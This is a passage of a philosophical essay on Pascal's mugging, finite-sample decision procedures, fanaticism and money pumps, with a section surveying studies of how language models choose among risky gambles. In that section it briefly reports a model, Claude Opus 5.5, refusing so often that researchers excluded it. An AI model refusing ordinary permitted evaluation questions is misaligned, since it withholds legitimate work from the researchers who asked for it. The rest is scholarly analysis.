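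Sampling also creates a curvature premium when payoffs are not proportional to the number of people using an action. Suppose the cost of taking a road is 2x², where x is the share of drivers on it. If half of all drivers use the road, the true cost is 0.5. A player who observes ten drivers estimates the share correctly on average, but the estimate has a variance of 0.025. The road therefore looks worse than it is, with an average inferred cost of 2 × (0.25 + 0.025) = 0.55.

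For large samples, Osawa can approximate the equilibrium by adding both premiums to the true payoffs and treating players as if they had complete information. For a fixed level of choice noise, the premiums shrink in proportion to 1/k. The resulting rule is explicit and resembles the samplers' behaviour, but the premiums depend on the sample size and on what the rest of the population does.

### Applying a discounting rule to a game

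Taking the Nash equilibrium as given and adding a rule that ignores small probabilities does not predict how a population of samplers behaves in the prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 0.15. If everyone defects, cooperating yields −0.15 for certain and defecting yields 0 for certain. With no small probability to ignore, every discounting rule recommends defection, whatever its threshold.

With two trials per action, however, 28% of samplers cooperate. Defecting is a lottery with a 28% chance of 1.15 units, so its expected value is 0.32. That value rises to 0.45 with seven trials and falls to zero with eight. The number of trials therefore affects both the lottery and how accurately a player estimates it.

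Applying the rule to the actual odds in the population doesn't solve the problem. Defection has a higher payoff against both cooperators and defectors, so all the discounting rules still choose it. At k = 2 this matches what most samplers choose, but 28% of them cooperate. Such minority choices affect only the planner in a one-person decision, but here they determine how often everyone else meets a cooperator. A rule that predicts only the majority choice therefore gets the odds wrong for the whole population.

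## Testing the planner with a Pascal's mugging

Like other players, a mugger affects the planner's odds and payoffs, but a mugger can also tailor the promise to how the planner decides. A finite-sample planner almost never pays for a wild promise, however large. This protection comes from sampling outcomes, so an agent with little computing power that decides in another way may not have it.

### The argument from limited computing power

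In *Open thread, Dec. 15* (2014), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter now listed as "[anonymous]" argued that sampling defeats the mugging. According to this commenter, an agent with limited computing power should draw a limited number of possible worlds from its model and compare its actions only in those worlds. Worlds in which a mugger tells the truth are so improbable that the agent will almost never draw one, so it can keep its wallet without putting an upper limit on its utilities. As its computing power grows, its estimates approach the true expected utilities.

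A user called DanielLC asked why the agent should use randomness at all, when it could work out what a sampler would probably do after n samples and then do that. The commenter answered that sampling is far faster than an exact calculation with many unknowns. If the agent knows the probability p that the promise is true, it can follow DanielLC's suggestion by refusing whenever (1 − p)^n is above 1/2, which removes the small chance that the sampler pays. But the agent is then following an explicit threshold, refusing when p is below about 0.69/n, and it needs to know p, which a sampler never has to calculate.

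Another user, named bogus, objected that importance sampling would not ignore the mugger. The commenter replied that the agent would almost never give in, however it sampled, but this is true only of plain sampling. A planner using utility-weighted sampling would spend about 99% of its simulations on Bostrom's mugger, who offers a 10^−16 chance of 10^18 happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day.

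### What the mugger can gain from a plain sampler

Suppose paying costs 1 unit and the promised payoff U arrives with probability p. In every simulated world without the payoff, paying is 1 unit worse than refusing. The planner can therefore pay only if at least one of its n draws contains the payoff, which has probability

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

For p = 10^−20 and a million samples, the limit is 10^−14. For a given p, the limit does not depend on the size of the promise. Once U is larger than n, a single draw is enough to make the planner pay, so a larger promise can't make it pay more often. If the larger promise is also harder to believe, p falls and the planner pays less often.

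The limit holds only if nothing else differs between the two options in the simulations. Suppose the rest of Pascal's life varies with a standard deviation of 1,000 happy days, and the planner draws a million lives independently for each option. The difference between the two averages then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 days, so in about 24% of runs the planner gives up a wallet worth one happy day. It would do so just as often if the mugger had promised nothing. If the planner uses the same draws for both options, the rest of Pascal's life is the same under each, and the limit holds.

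A mugger who knows n can do better with a modest promise than by claiming magic powers. Suppose the planner draws 100 samples, and the mugger asks for 1 unit and promises 101 in return, with a 0.8% chance that the story is true. The expected payoff is only 0.81 units. But a single sample containing the payoff raises the average to 1.01 units, which is enough for the planner to pay, and at least one such sample appears in 1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 55% of runs.

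The planner's losses also add up over repeated offers. With p = 10^−16 and a million samples, the planner pays about once in 10 billion offers. A program that made a trillion such offers a day to copies of the planner would collect about 100 wallets a day. With p = 10^−20, it would collect about one every 100 days.

The limit np also applies only to how often the planner pays, and the mugger can ask for more than a wallet. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* mentions demands such as help with bombing buildings or a lifetime spent searching the Bible for hidden messages. In a run that contains the payoff once, the planner values the promise at U/n, which is a trillion happy days for Bostrom's mugger and a million samples. It would accept any price below that. If the mugger always asked for slightly less than U/n, and the planner could afford it, the average payment per offer would be about

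np × U/n = pU

An agent that maximises expected utility would pay no more than this. A larger promise therefore doesn't help the mugger if the price is fixed, but it lets the mugger charge more. Only the planner's wealth limits how much it can lose.

A swindler can also exploit the planner's neglect of rare outcomes directly. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a friend who treats every probability up to 1/20 as zero, and so plays a game with a twenty-sided die that pays a penny on 19 faces and costs a fortune on the last. With a million samples, the planner would almost always accept a similar game in which the chance of the loss was 1 in a billion.

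Faster computers weaken the protection. The planner becomes more likely than not to pay Bostrom's mugger at about 6.9 × 10^15 samples. Drawing that many takes about 220 years at a million samples per second, but only 80 days at a billion per second. If the planner chooses its own sample budget, a larger promise can also lead it to draw more samples.

### Writing the promise down

An agent can lose the protection entirely without any increase in computing power. Suppose it reads the mugger's offer and thinks it through as follows:

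1. It notes the promised payoff, say 10^30 units.
2. It writes down a probability that the promise is true, say 10^−20.
3. It multiplies the two and gets 10^10 units.
4. It compares this with the price of 1 unit and pays.

These steps don't depend on the number of samples. A planner with a million samples has a probability of about 10^−14 of including the payoff in its calculation. An agent that follows these steps always includes it, because the mugger has just described it. Multiplying two numbers takes almost no computing power, so an agent with very little computing power can still fall for the mugging. The commenter's argument therefore applies only to agents that sample outcomes, which not all bounded agents do.

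Thinking about the offer many times and taking a vote does not restore the protection. Suppose an agent reasons about the offer many separate times, each time estimating the probability and multiplying it by the promised payoff. Its probability estimates range from 10^−25 to 10^−15, with the exponents spread evenly.

| Promised payoff | Lines of reasoning that favour paying 1 unit |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 0% |
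| 10^18 | 30% |
| 10^20 | 50% |
| 10^22 | 70% |
| 10^25 | 100% |

Once the promise exceeds 10^20, the majority vote is to pay. Every line of reasoning includes the offer, so the vote measures how many arguments favour paying, while a planner's sample measures how often the payoff occurs. Even at the highest estimate of the payoff's probability, 10^−15, a planner that draws a million outcomes would pay at most once in a billion runs, whichever promise in the table it received.

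Averaging the estimates can be worse than voting. If 99 lines of reasoning give a probability of 10^−25 and one gives 10^−15, the average is about 10^−17. A planner that averages would then accept a promise of slightly more than 10^17, whereas one that votes would accept only if the promise exceeded 10^25.

An agent could also imagine outcomes after hearing the offer and average them as it would samples, but the offer may affect what it imagines. If the mugger keeps the promise in one of ten imagined outcomes, the agent treats that outcome as 10% likely. The limit np holds only if the simulator produces the payoff no more often than the agent believes it would occur, even when someone has just described it in detail.

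### What language models do

Language models can write out an expected value calculation, so it matters whether they act on one. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. They ran each model at two temperatures, with the higher one making its answers more random. The median bid was $20 at temperature 0 and $10 at temperature 0.7. Only two or three models failed to give a finite bid.

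These bids are consistent with finite-sample planning, since a planner's majority price is $10 with about 170 samples and $20 with about 170,000. But Huang and colleagues also asked about a version that stops after 20 tosses and has an expected value of $21. At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 models bid in line with this value, and at 0.7, 26 did. Cutting off the game removes its largest prizes, so a planner would bid the same or slightly less than before. Many of the models bid more, apparently because they could now calculate a finite expected value.

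The models' answers to repeated play support the same conclusion. When Huang and colleagues gave the models $10,000 for 100 plays, about half bid the full $100 per play, although 100 plays typically return only about $9 per play. A planner would need about 2 × 10^29 samples to price a single play at $100.

The low bids in the original game may just be familiar answers to a famous puzzle. Huang and colleagues can't tell where the bids come from. They switched off extended reasoning for most of the models and asked only for a number. When they added an instruction to imagine being human, about two thirds of the response patterns in the modified games stayed the same.

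*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of calculation. It offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a certain amount, and measured the amount at which each model switched. An agent that maximises expected tokens would switch at about 9.5 on the paper's scale. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Early models came closer to 9.5 when they could see all the choices together or write out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

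Older models could usually do the arithmetic too. Mikaelson and colleagues examined 13,538 replies in which a model had chosen the option with the lower expected value. Most models had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and it was rarely wrong. The older models were more likely to give the story more weight than the numbers. When GPT models chose the higher expected value, the older model ignored the story in 35% of replies and the newer one in 93%. Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, but the models' choices also shifted toward the higher expected value.

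Claude Opus 5 is an exception, as it was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble that would allow an average of 45. It calculated the average and still chose 14, on the grounds that more autonomy was not the right thing to maximise. A model that checks whether the stated number is the right goal might reject a mugger for reasons that a larger promised payoff can't outweigh. The later Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.

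Some newer models also became more cautious as the stakes rose. At an expected value of $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5 discounted gambles by 24% and GPT-5.6 Sol by about 8%. A mugger could offset a 24% discount by promising a third more. However, all of these gambles had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues leave extreme payoffs with very small probabilities to future work.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested probabilities as low as 1%. They asked 54 models to advise someone choosing between a guaranteed sum, which varied, and a 1% chance of either $10 million or $1 billion. Each model's score is an average over these two lotteries and three with better odds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rare prizes. A person may also sensibly prefer a guaranteed $5 million to a 1% chance of $1 billion, because money becomes less useful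 the more you have.

A probability of 1% is still 100 trillion times the probability in Bostrom's mugging. Even tests with smaller probabilities might not predict how a model would respond to a mugger. Fish and colleagues found that a model's answers to survey questions about risk predicted how risky its advice was on dilemmas people had written about their own lives, but its choices between lotteries did not.

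How a model receives the odds may matter as much as its attitude to risk. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models with either stated probabilities or lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much like maximisers of expected payoff in both cases, while the choices of conversational models differed considerably between the two. A model that averages a list acts as a finite-sample planner using samples that someone else has drawn. For the lottery in the standard example, 90% of lists of 100 past outcomes don't include the prize, and a model that averages one of these takes the certain unit. If the model is instead told that the chance is 1 in 1,000, it multiplies the prize by that chance and takes the lottery. A mugger gives the model a description rather than a list of outcomes from which the payoff could be missing.

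### Making the probability fall as the promise grows

An agent that multiplies probability by payoff could become more sceptical as the promised payoff grows. Suppose it assigns probability 0.001 / U^a to a promise of U units. The expected gain is then 0.001 × U^(1−a), which grows with U if a < 1, stays constant if a = 1, and shrinks if a > 1.

| Scepticism | Expected gain, U = 10^6 | Expected gain, U = 10^12 |
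|---|---|---|
| a = 1/2, slower than the promise grows | 1 | 1,000 |
| a = 1, in proportion | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| a = 2, faster | 10^−9 | 10^−15 |

With a = 1/2, the mugger only has to promise more. With a = 1 or a = 2, raising the promise doesn't help.

LessWrong's reference page on the mugging summarises the economist Robin Hanson's argument for proportional scepticism. If one person can decide the fate of N others who have no such power in return, only about one person in N can be in that position. An agent should therefore consider itself about N times less likely to be that person.

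The penalty is hard to apply only to muggers. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty also makes people absurdly doubtful about their influence on the future. If stopping global warming would affect trillions of people over the coming centuries, the starting probability that anyone alive now can stop it would be about one in trillions. Hanson's reasoning also weakens if the universe contains infinitely many people, since any number of them could then be in a position to affect huge numbers of others.

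The essay nevertheless prefers proportional scepticism because it supposedly treats one large mugging and many small ones alike, but it can treat them differently. Suppose an agent's scepticism makes every promise worth 0.05 units, whatever its size. The agent refuses to give up a wallet worth 1 unit. The mugger then splits the deal into 100 offers, each asking for 0.01 units and promising a hundredth of the original payoff. If the agent judges each offer separately, it expects to gain 0.04 units every time, so it hands over the whole wallet.

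Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, attack a similar defence in a continuation of Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal gives a promise of x happy days a probability of 1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)), so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also puts the chance that the mugger will promise x days at 1/2^x. The mugger then introduces a boss, who will provide 2^x more muggers, each making the same promise. The factors of 2^x cancel, and the possible promise of x days adds

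x / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

to the expected gain. As x grows, this approaches one millionth and never falls back. The sum over all x is therefore infinite, as in the St. Petersburg game. Believing in the boss with a probability of only 1 in 10^18 doesn't help, because an infinite sum divided by 10^18 is still infinite.

Pascal can keep his wallet by making the probability fall exponentially with x, but his only reason for doing so is to keep the wallet. The problem is general. LessWrong cites a proof by Peter de Blanc that expected utilities are undefined for an agent that gives every computable hypothesis some probability and has no upper limit on its utilities. A sample average stays finite in such cases only because the number of draws is limited.

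### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan respond differently to the mugger, who has drawn attention to a tiny chance of bliss if Pascal pays. They point out that another stranger might give Pascal the same bliss because he refused. If Pascal has no more reason to expect one than the other, the two possibilities cancel, leaving only the loss of his wallet. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* similarly notes that an offer should bring rival hypotheses to mind, such as that the mugger is an evil tempter.

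Under this reply, small probabilities can still matter. A slight increase in the risk of a car accident counts, because refusing to drive carries no matching risk. The reply also explains why the mugging seems persuasive, since the mugger describes only one side.

However, the cancellation has to be extremely precise. Suppose the chance of 10^18 happy days is 10^−16 if Pascal pays and 1% lower if he refuses. The difference is worth 10^−18 × 10^18 = 1 day, as much as the wallet. If the mugger promises 10^24 days, a difference of one part in 100 million is enough. Larger promises magnify any imbalance, so the reply works only if the two chances are exactly equal or the chance is higher when Pascal refuses.

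Hiller and Hasan give a reason to think that the balance tips against the mugger. Someone with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet, so asking for one is evidence that the mugger lacks them. If people with such powers are 1,000 times less likely to attempt a mugging than people without them, the attempt lowers a probability of 10^−16 to about 10^−19. This reasoning seems right for a shabby stranger in an alley. But an agent that relies on it still lets remote possibilities decide its choice, and a mugger with a better explanation for wanting the wallet could tip the balance back.

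A planner that uses utility-weighted sampling would still be vulnerable if the chances of bliss from paying and refusing cancelled exactly. If each choice carried a 10^−16 chance of 10^18 days of bliss, nearly all the planner's simulations would include one of these two rewards. With a single simulation, it would pay in 49.8% of runs.

### Capping utility or ignoring the outlandish

An agent whose utilities have an upper limit B will not give up c units of utility for a promise with a probability below c/B. With a limit of 10^12 units, it refuses to give up 1 unit for any chance smaller than 1 in a trillion. The limit is the most dependable of the defences against larger promises, because the mugger can't promise more than B. But the threshold falls as c falls, so the agent would still give up 0.0001 units for a 10^−16 chance of the maximum.

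*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the drawbacks of limiting utility are too great. An agent that had reached its limit would have no reason to do anything more, and an agent meant to relieve suffering would stop caring about additional people if the population outgrew the limit. The designer also has to choose the limit, B, in advance. If B is too high, the agent pays muggers, and if it is too low, the agent neglects real opportunities. A limit that utility approaches but never reaches would avoid complete indifference, though the value of helping more people would still shrink to almost nothing.

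In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes that agents may ignore outlandish possibilities rather than improbable ones. If a warlord offered to take pocket change and release medicine for millions of children only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days, Kaczmarek would accept. Kaczmarek would walk away from a man who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic, even if both offers had the same expected value, because snow in Los Angeles fits our ordinary understanding of the world, while the magic fits only accounts of the world that we hardly believe at all.

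A finite-sample planner can't make this distinction. If both offers had a 1 in a billion chance of success, it would refuse both in 99.9% of runs with a million samples. Kaczmarek's rule requires a judgement about which accounts of the world are worth believing. The warlord can still lie, but a swindler can't make up for an implausible story with a bigger promise, because at some point the promise itself becomes outlandish.

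## Judging a risk attitude that depends on computing power

A planner that refuses to pay Bostrom's mugger will usually pay if it draws enough extra samples, even though its beliefs and values haven't changed. Computing power is an odd basis for a risk attitude, and a trader can make money from a planner whose attitude depends on it.

### Selling at 1 and buying back at 5

Suppose a planner owns the lottery from the standard example, which is worth 10 units. A trader offers 1 unit for it and wants an answer within a ten-thousandth of a second. At a million draws per second, the planner has time for 100 draws. In 90.5% of runs, the planner draws no prize, values the lottery at 0 and sells it.

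The trader then offers the lottery back for 5 units and gives the planner a hundredth of a second, enough for 10,000 draws. Each prize drawn adds 10,000 / 10,000 = 1 unit to the average, so the planner buys if it draws at least six prizes, which happens in 93% of runs. The planner ends up with its original lottery and 4 units less in 0.905 × 0.93 ≈ 84% of attempts.

The trader takes little risk. If the planner won't sell, nothing happens, and if it sells but doesn't buy back, the trader has paid 1 unit for a lottery worth 10. Keeping the samples stopped the planner from trading Efron's dice in circles, but it doesn't help here. If the planner adds 9,900 new draws to the first 100, it still buys the lottery back about 93% of the time.

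An agent with a fixed threshold of 1 in 500 would sell the lottery for 1 unit. Judged by expected utility, it does worse than the planner, losing 9 units instead of 4, but it never buys back something it has just sold.

Explicit discounting rules can also lead an agent to pay for a change of mind, as in Kosonen's money pump. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) gives an example with two boxes and a threshold of 0.05.

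| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

An agent using Tail Discounting cuts off the million and values the risky box at $20. It values the safe box at (0.85 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000) / 0.9 = $65, so it pays a fee to get the safe box instead of the risky one. The agent then learns whether the boxes belong to the 90% case. If they do, the risky box holds $20 and the safe one $10. If they don't, the risky box has an even chance of holding a million. Either way, the agent pays again to switch to the risky box, which it could have had for free at the start.

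In Barrett's case, the agent at least learns something about the boxes between the two payments, but the planner learns nothing new about the lottery. Its simulator gives the prize a 1 in 1,000 chance both times.

### Dangers that add up

Suppose a planner draws 1,000 samples each time it decides whether to take a precaution that lowers its payoff by 1 unit. Without the precaution, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that lowers the payoff by a million units, so the precaution prevents an average loss of 100 units. In about 90% of decisions (0.9999^1,000), none of the samples contains a disaster, so the planner skips the precaution.

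An agent that took this risk 10,000 times without the precaution would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The planner takes the precaution only when its samples include a disaster, which happens in roughly 10% of decisions, so it lowers that chance only to 60%.

Someone could exploit this too. A reader of Kaj Sotala's forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes an "Inverse Lottery" in which 10,000 people take tickets. One randomly chosen person pays $20,000, and everyone else receives $1. A planner with 1,000 samples accepts a ticket in 90% of runs. The organiser makes $20,000 − $9,999 = $10,001 per round.

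The usual remedy is to judge the whole series of decisions at once. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the chance of dying in a car is about one in a million per 500 miles and about 1 in 100 over a lifetime. A planner that decides about its seat belt one mile at a time, with a million samples for each decision, sees a fatal crash in about 0.2% of decisions. If each sample instead simulates a lifetime of driving, just 100 samples will include a fatal crash 63% of the time. A commenter on the post adds that a driver who judges each trip separately still has a reason to buckle up, because the driver can foresee that any argument for skipping the belt today will also justify skipping it tomorrow.

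In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao uses long series of decisions to argue for maximizing expected value in general. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse agents, when faced with the whole series, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. To use this remedy, the planner needs a simulator that covers the whole series, which is the same obstacle that Lundgren and Stefánsson's regulators faced.

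### Error or preference?

Perhaps the planner is only making mistakes and has no attitude to small probabilities. The average utility of its samples approaches the expected utility as the number of samples grows, provided the expected utility is finite. On this reading, expected utility is the planner's standard of right choice, which determines which option is best, and sampling is its decision procedure for trying to find that option. Limiting the number of samples can make the procedure less accurate without changing the standard.

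The planner's choices support this reading because they follow a pattern that nobody would choose as a policy towards risk. An agent that preferred to ignore 1 in 1,000 chances would ignore them every time. But the planner with 100 samples ignores the prize in most runs, greatly overvalues it in the rest, and can't tell the good lottery from the bad one with the 500-unit prize.

One way to tell an error from a preference is to show the agent more samples and see whether it endorses the correction. A planner might refuse the standard lottery because it drew 100 outcomes and none was a prize. It switches to the lottery when it is shown 10,000 outcomes that include ten prizes, so its refusal was an error. An agent with a threshold of 1 in 500 still refuses after seeing the same outcomes, because it knew the probability all along, so its refusal was a preference.

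If this test shows that neglecting the lottery was an error, it also shows that refusing to pay the mugger was one. When the planner sees 10^18 simulated outcomes of Bostrom's offer, about 100 of which contain the reward, it values the promise at about 100 happy days and pays. A designer who accepts the correction in only one of these cases is using some standard besides expected utility, and has to say what it is. In the St. Petersburg game, the test never reaches a final answer, because each larger sample tends to raise the price the planner would pay.

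Nicholas J. J. Smith (a different philosopher from Martin Smith) argues that limited computing power could itself make it right to ignore small probabilities. He reasons that rules for practical activities have to tolerate small errors, so an agent may treat probabilities below some small number ε as zero. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, objects that this new rule would also have to tolerate small errors. If agents may ignore anything below ε, and need not be exact about that, they may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on until they may ignore everything. The objection doesn't apply to sampling as a mere procedure, since using it doesn't require claiming that agents may ignore the outcomes it misses.

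### Better grounds for a threshold

People who think that keeping the wallet is right need something other than the speed of a computer to justify the threshold.

Sotala suggests ignoring a probability if the event would be expected to happen less than once over all the choices in a lifetime. The long-run argument for expected utility doesn't cover gambles that will almost certainly never pay off within one life. Someone who accepted a deal with a 10^−21 chance of success every second for 60 years would accept about 1.9 billion deals, and the chance that none of them paid off would be 99.9999999998%.

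Sotala concedes that the threshold of "once" is arbitrary and probably too high, because it would mean not wearing seat belts. A reader also objects that someone who lives 80 years would let a catastrophe that strikes every 79.99 years dominate all their decisions, but would ignore one that strikes every 80.01 years.

In a smoother version of this idea, the planner sets the number of samples per decision to the number of similar decisions it expects to face. The chance that a disaster appears among the samples for one decision then equals the chance of suffering at least one disaster if the planner takes the risk every time. For the 1 in 10,000 disaster, with 10,000 decisions and 10,000 samples, both chances are 63%. The sample budget is then justified by the number of decisions, so a faster computer would be no reason to raise it.

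It is hard to decide whose lifetime should count. Monton also argues that people live only once, and Wilkinson replies that this may be a reasonable basis for choices about one's own life but is less convincing in ethics. How well the world goes depends on the decisions of a great many agents, and across all of them even gambles with a very small chance of success will sometimes succeed. If ten billion people each faced 10,000 such decisions, the matching number of samples would be 10^14 instead of 10,000.

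Rethink Priorities bases the threshold on evidence. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. For very improbable events, an agent often can't tell from the evidence whether a probability is tiny or zero, so it may treat it as zero. Maximising expected utility remains the right principle, but the agent can no longer follow it reliably. Some arbitrariness remains because the agent still has to decide how precise its evidence must be, and Rethink Priorities describes the problem as "pushed back" rather than solved.

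This threshold can differ from the planner's in either direction. In the standard example, the planner with 100 samples neglects the prize even though its probability is known to be exactly 1 in 1,000, which leaves nothing vague to round down. With 10^17 samples, the planner would take Bostrom's mugger seriously even if the probability in its simulator were a wild guess, because drawing more samples improves its estimate of what the simulator implies without testing whether the simulator is right.

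Vague evidence doesn't always favour rounding a tiny probability down to zero. Rethink Priorities considers a missile whose chance of stopping a deadly asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Wasting money on the missile would be much less serious than giving up a chance to save everyone, so the agent has reason to act on the higher figure. But once the size of the stakes affects the rounding, a mugger can try to exploit this by promising more.

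A third basis for the threshold is the agent's own reliability. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes that an AI system ignore any hypothesis less likely than a serious failure of its own reasoning or perception. The probability of such a failure might be 10^−10 for a well-designed system. Razdan argues that the failure would explain apparent evidence for the hypothesis better than the hypothesis itself would.

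That isn't true in general. Suppose the system reads that a particular ticket has won a lottery with 10^12 tickets. The ticket's chance of winning was 10^−12, well below the threshold. But a faulty system could have reported any of the 10^12 numbers, so the chance of a fault producing this one is about 10^−10 × 10^−12 = 10^−22. This is far smaller than 10^−12, so the system should believe what it read. Razdan's argument works better for muggers, since a faulty or deceived system might well believe in magic powers.

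One objection is that the system would ignore grave but improbable dangers. Razdan replies that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than such failures, and that separate safety analyses can use other thresholds. Using other thresholds, however, means giving up on a single one. The proposal also makes a less reliable system ignore more dangers. Reliability depends partly on hardware, though unlike speed it affects how far a system should trust its own conclusions.

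### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* proposes a rule that needs no threshold chosen in advance. The total value of an outcome is what the agent's choice yields plus a background amount that the agent can't affect, such as all the other good and bad in the world. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. Tarsney suggests that a rational agent must take a dominating option but may otherwise choose freely.

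A calculation shows how this produces a threshold. Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. Let b be its average distance from the peak. A lottery with a chance p of U units then dominates a certain 1 unit exactly when

p × (1 − e^(−U/b)) ≥ 1 − e^(−1/b)

The bracket on the left is always less than 1, so if p is below about 1/b, the agent may turn down the lottery however large the prize is. With b = 100, the agent may turn down the lottery in the standard example. With b = 10,000, the left side is 0.00063 and the right side is 0.0001, so the agent has to take it.

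This threshold comes from what the agent knows about the world, which makes it much less arbitrary than a sample budget. But the agent may still have to pay Bostrom's mugger, because it must do so once b exceeds about 10^16 happy days. Eight billion people living happily would produce that many in about 3,400 years, so anyone who cares about humanity as a whole and has no idea how long it will last could easily be that uncertain. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* makes the general point that, with extreme uncertainty about the rest of the universe, Pascalian wagers are in a sense guaranteed to be better than the sure thing.

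### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of ranking uncertain options has at least one of three unattractive features. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the chance of getting any extra life is below 1 in 10^21.

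Someone who thinks every trade is an improvement, and whose ranking is transitive, has to prefer the last ticket to the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. A reckless agent will give up any sure payoff for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid agent refuses one of the trades, and would refuse it however large the new ticket's prize. An agent who is neither reckless nor timid must have a ranking that is not transitive, in which each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

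Suppose each year is worth one unit and the planner has 100 samples. What it does depends on how it handles ties:

- If it keeps its current ticket when the averages are equal, its majority choice is to accept every trade up to the 4,972nd, which leaves it with a 0.69% chance of living. It refuses the next trade whatever the payoff, because the new ticket's average is 0 in most runs. This planner is timid.
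- If it tosses a coin instead, and samples the two tickets independently, each of the first 6,000 trades looks like an improvement in at least 52% of runs. Yet the planner prefers the original ticket to the 6,000th in 78% of runs, so its majority choices are not transitive.

With more computing power, the timid planner makes more trades before it stops. With a million samples, it stops after 14,174 trades, and each tenfold increase in samples adds about 2,300 more. It would need about 4 × 10^21 samples to make all 50,000 trades. But for any given ticket, some number of samples is large enough for the planner to trade for it. If utilities have no upper limit, the planner is timid or intransitive at every fixed number of samples and approaches recklessness as that number grows.

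Wilkinson accepts recklessness, calling it fanaticism, because the alternatives look worse. Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against it, since people are often bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. A planner with 50 samples would make the same mistake in 61% of runs.

According to Wilkinson, anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let their ranking of two lotteries change when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences between lotteries. The planner avoids the first problem, because multiplying all payoffs by 10 multiplies all its averages by 10. It partly avoids the second, because a tiny change in probability only slightly changes how often it picks each option, although the option it picks most often does change.

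Barrett answers that the boundary between negligible and other probabilities is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Likewise, each of the devil's trades can seem acceptable even though the last ticket is clearly not worth having. Barrett thinks a large enough payoff can make up for a slight loss of probability only while the probability stays above the negligible range. The planner's blurred threshold comes from its sample budget, not from any judgement about what is negligible.

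Barrett also favours a different version of Tail Discounting, which ignores small chances of making a difference instead of small chances of an extreme result. Suppose a charity would certainly save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 10^−18 chance of producing 10^27 lives. Tail Discounting recommends the charity. But if there is also a 1% chance that 10^27 lives will exist whatever the agent does, a result that large is no longer rare, and Tail Discounting with a threshold of, say, 1 in 1,000 recommends the research. Barrett's version still recommends the charity, because the research is just as unlikely to make a difference as before.

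A planner that uses the same draws for both options agrees with Barrett's rule here, because the lives that exist anyway appear in both averages and cancel out. A planner that takes 100 independent draws per option picks the research in about 35% of runs, because in those runs the samples for the research happen to include more of the worlds with 10^27 lives.

The planner's choices can also form a cycle, a weakness it shares with Barrett's rule. Barrett describes a choice between a certain $1,000,000, a guaranteed $50 plus a 95% chance of $1,000,000, and a guaranteed $100 plus a 90% chance of $1,000,000. Moving from the first option to the second, or from the second to the third, adds $50 and lowers the chance of the million by 5 percentage points. With 13 shared draws, for which the threshold is about 5%, the planner accepts each of these changes in 51% of runs, but it prefers the first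 option to the third in 75% of runs. Its majority choices therefore favor the second option over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* explains why such a conflict is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent ignores events on a distant planet that it can't affect, and prefers a much higher chance of many more happy lives to a small chance of a few. The essay shows that these two principles commit the agent to accepting trades like the devil's, so the agent must either be reckless or give up transitivity. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that no theory can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

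Barrett replies that fanatics are even easier to exploit. Suppose a fanatic owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game and pays a small fee to exchange it for a ticket to a separate game whose prizes are all $1 higher. The new game then pays out, say, $3. Because the fanatic values an unplayed St. Petersburg ticket above any finite sum, they will give up the $3 and pay any further amount to get one back. A planner with a million samples makes the same trades, but it values the ticket at about $22.50 in a typical run, so it pays at most about $19.50 on top of the $3. With a thousand times as many samples, it would pay about $10 more.
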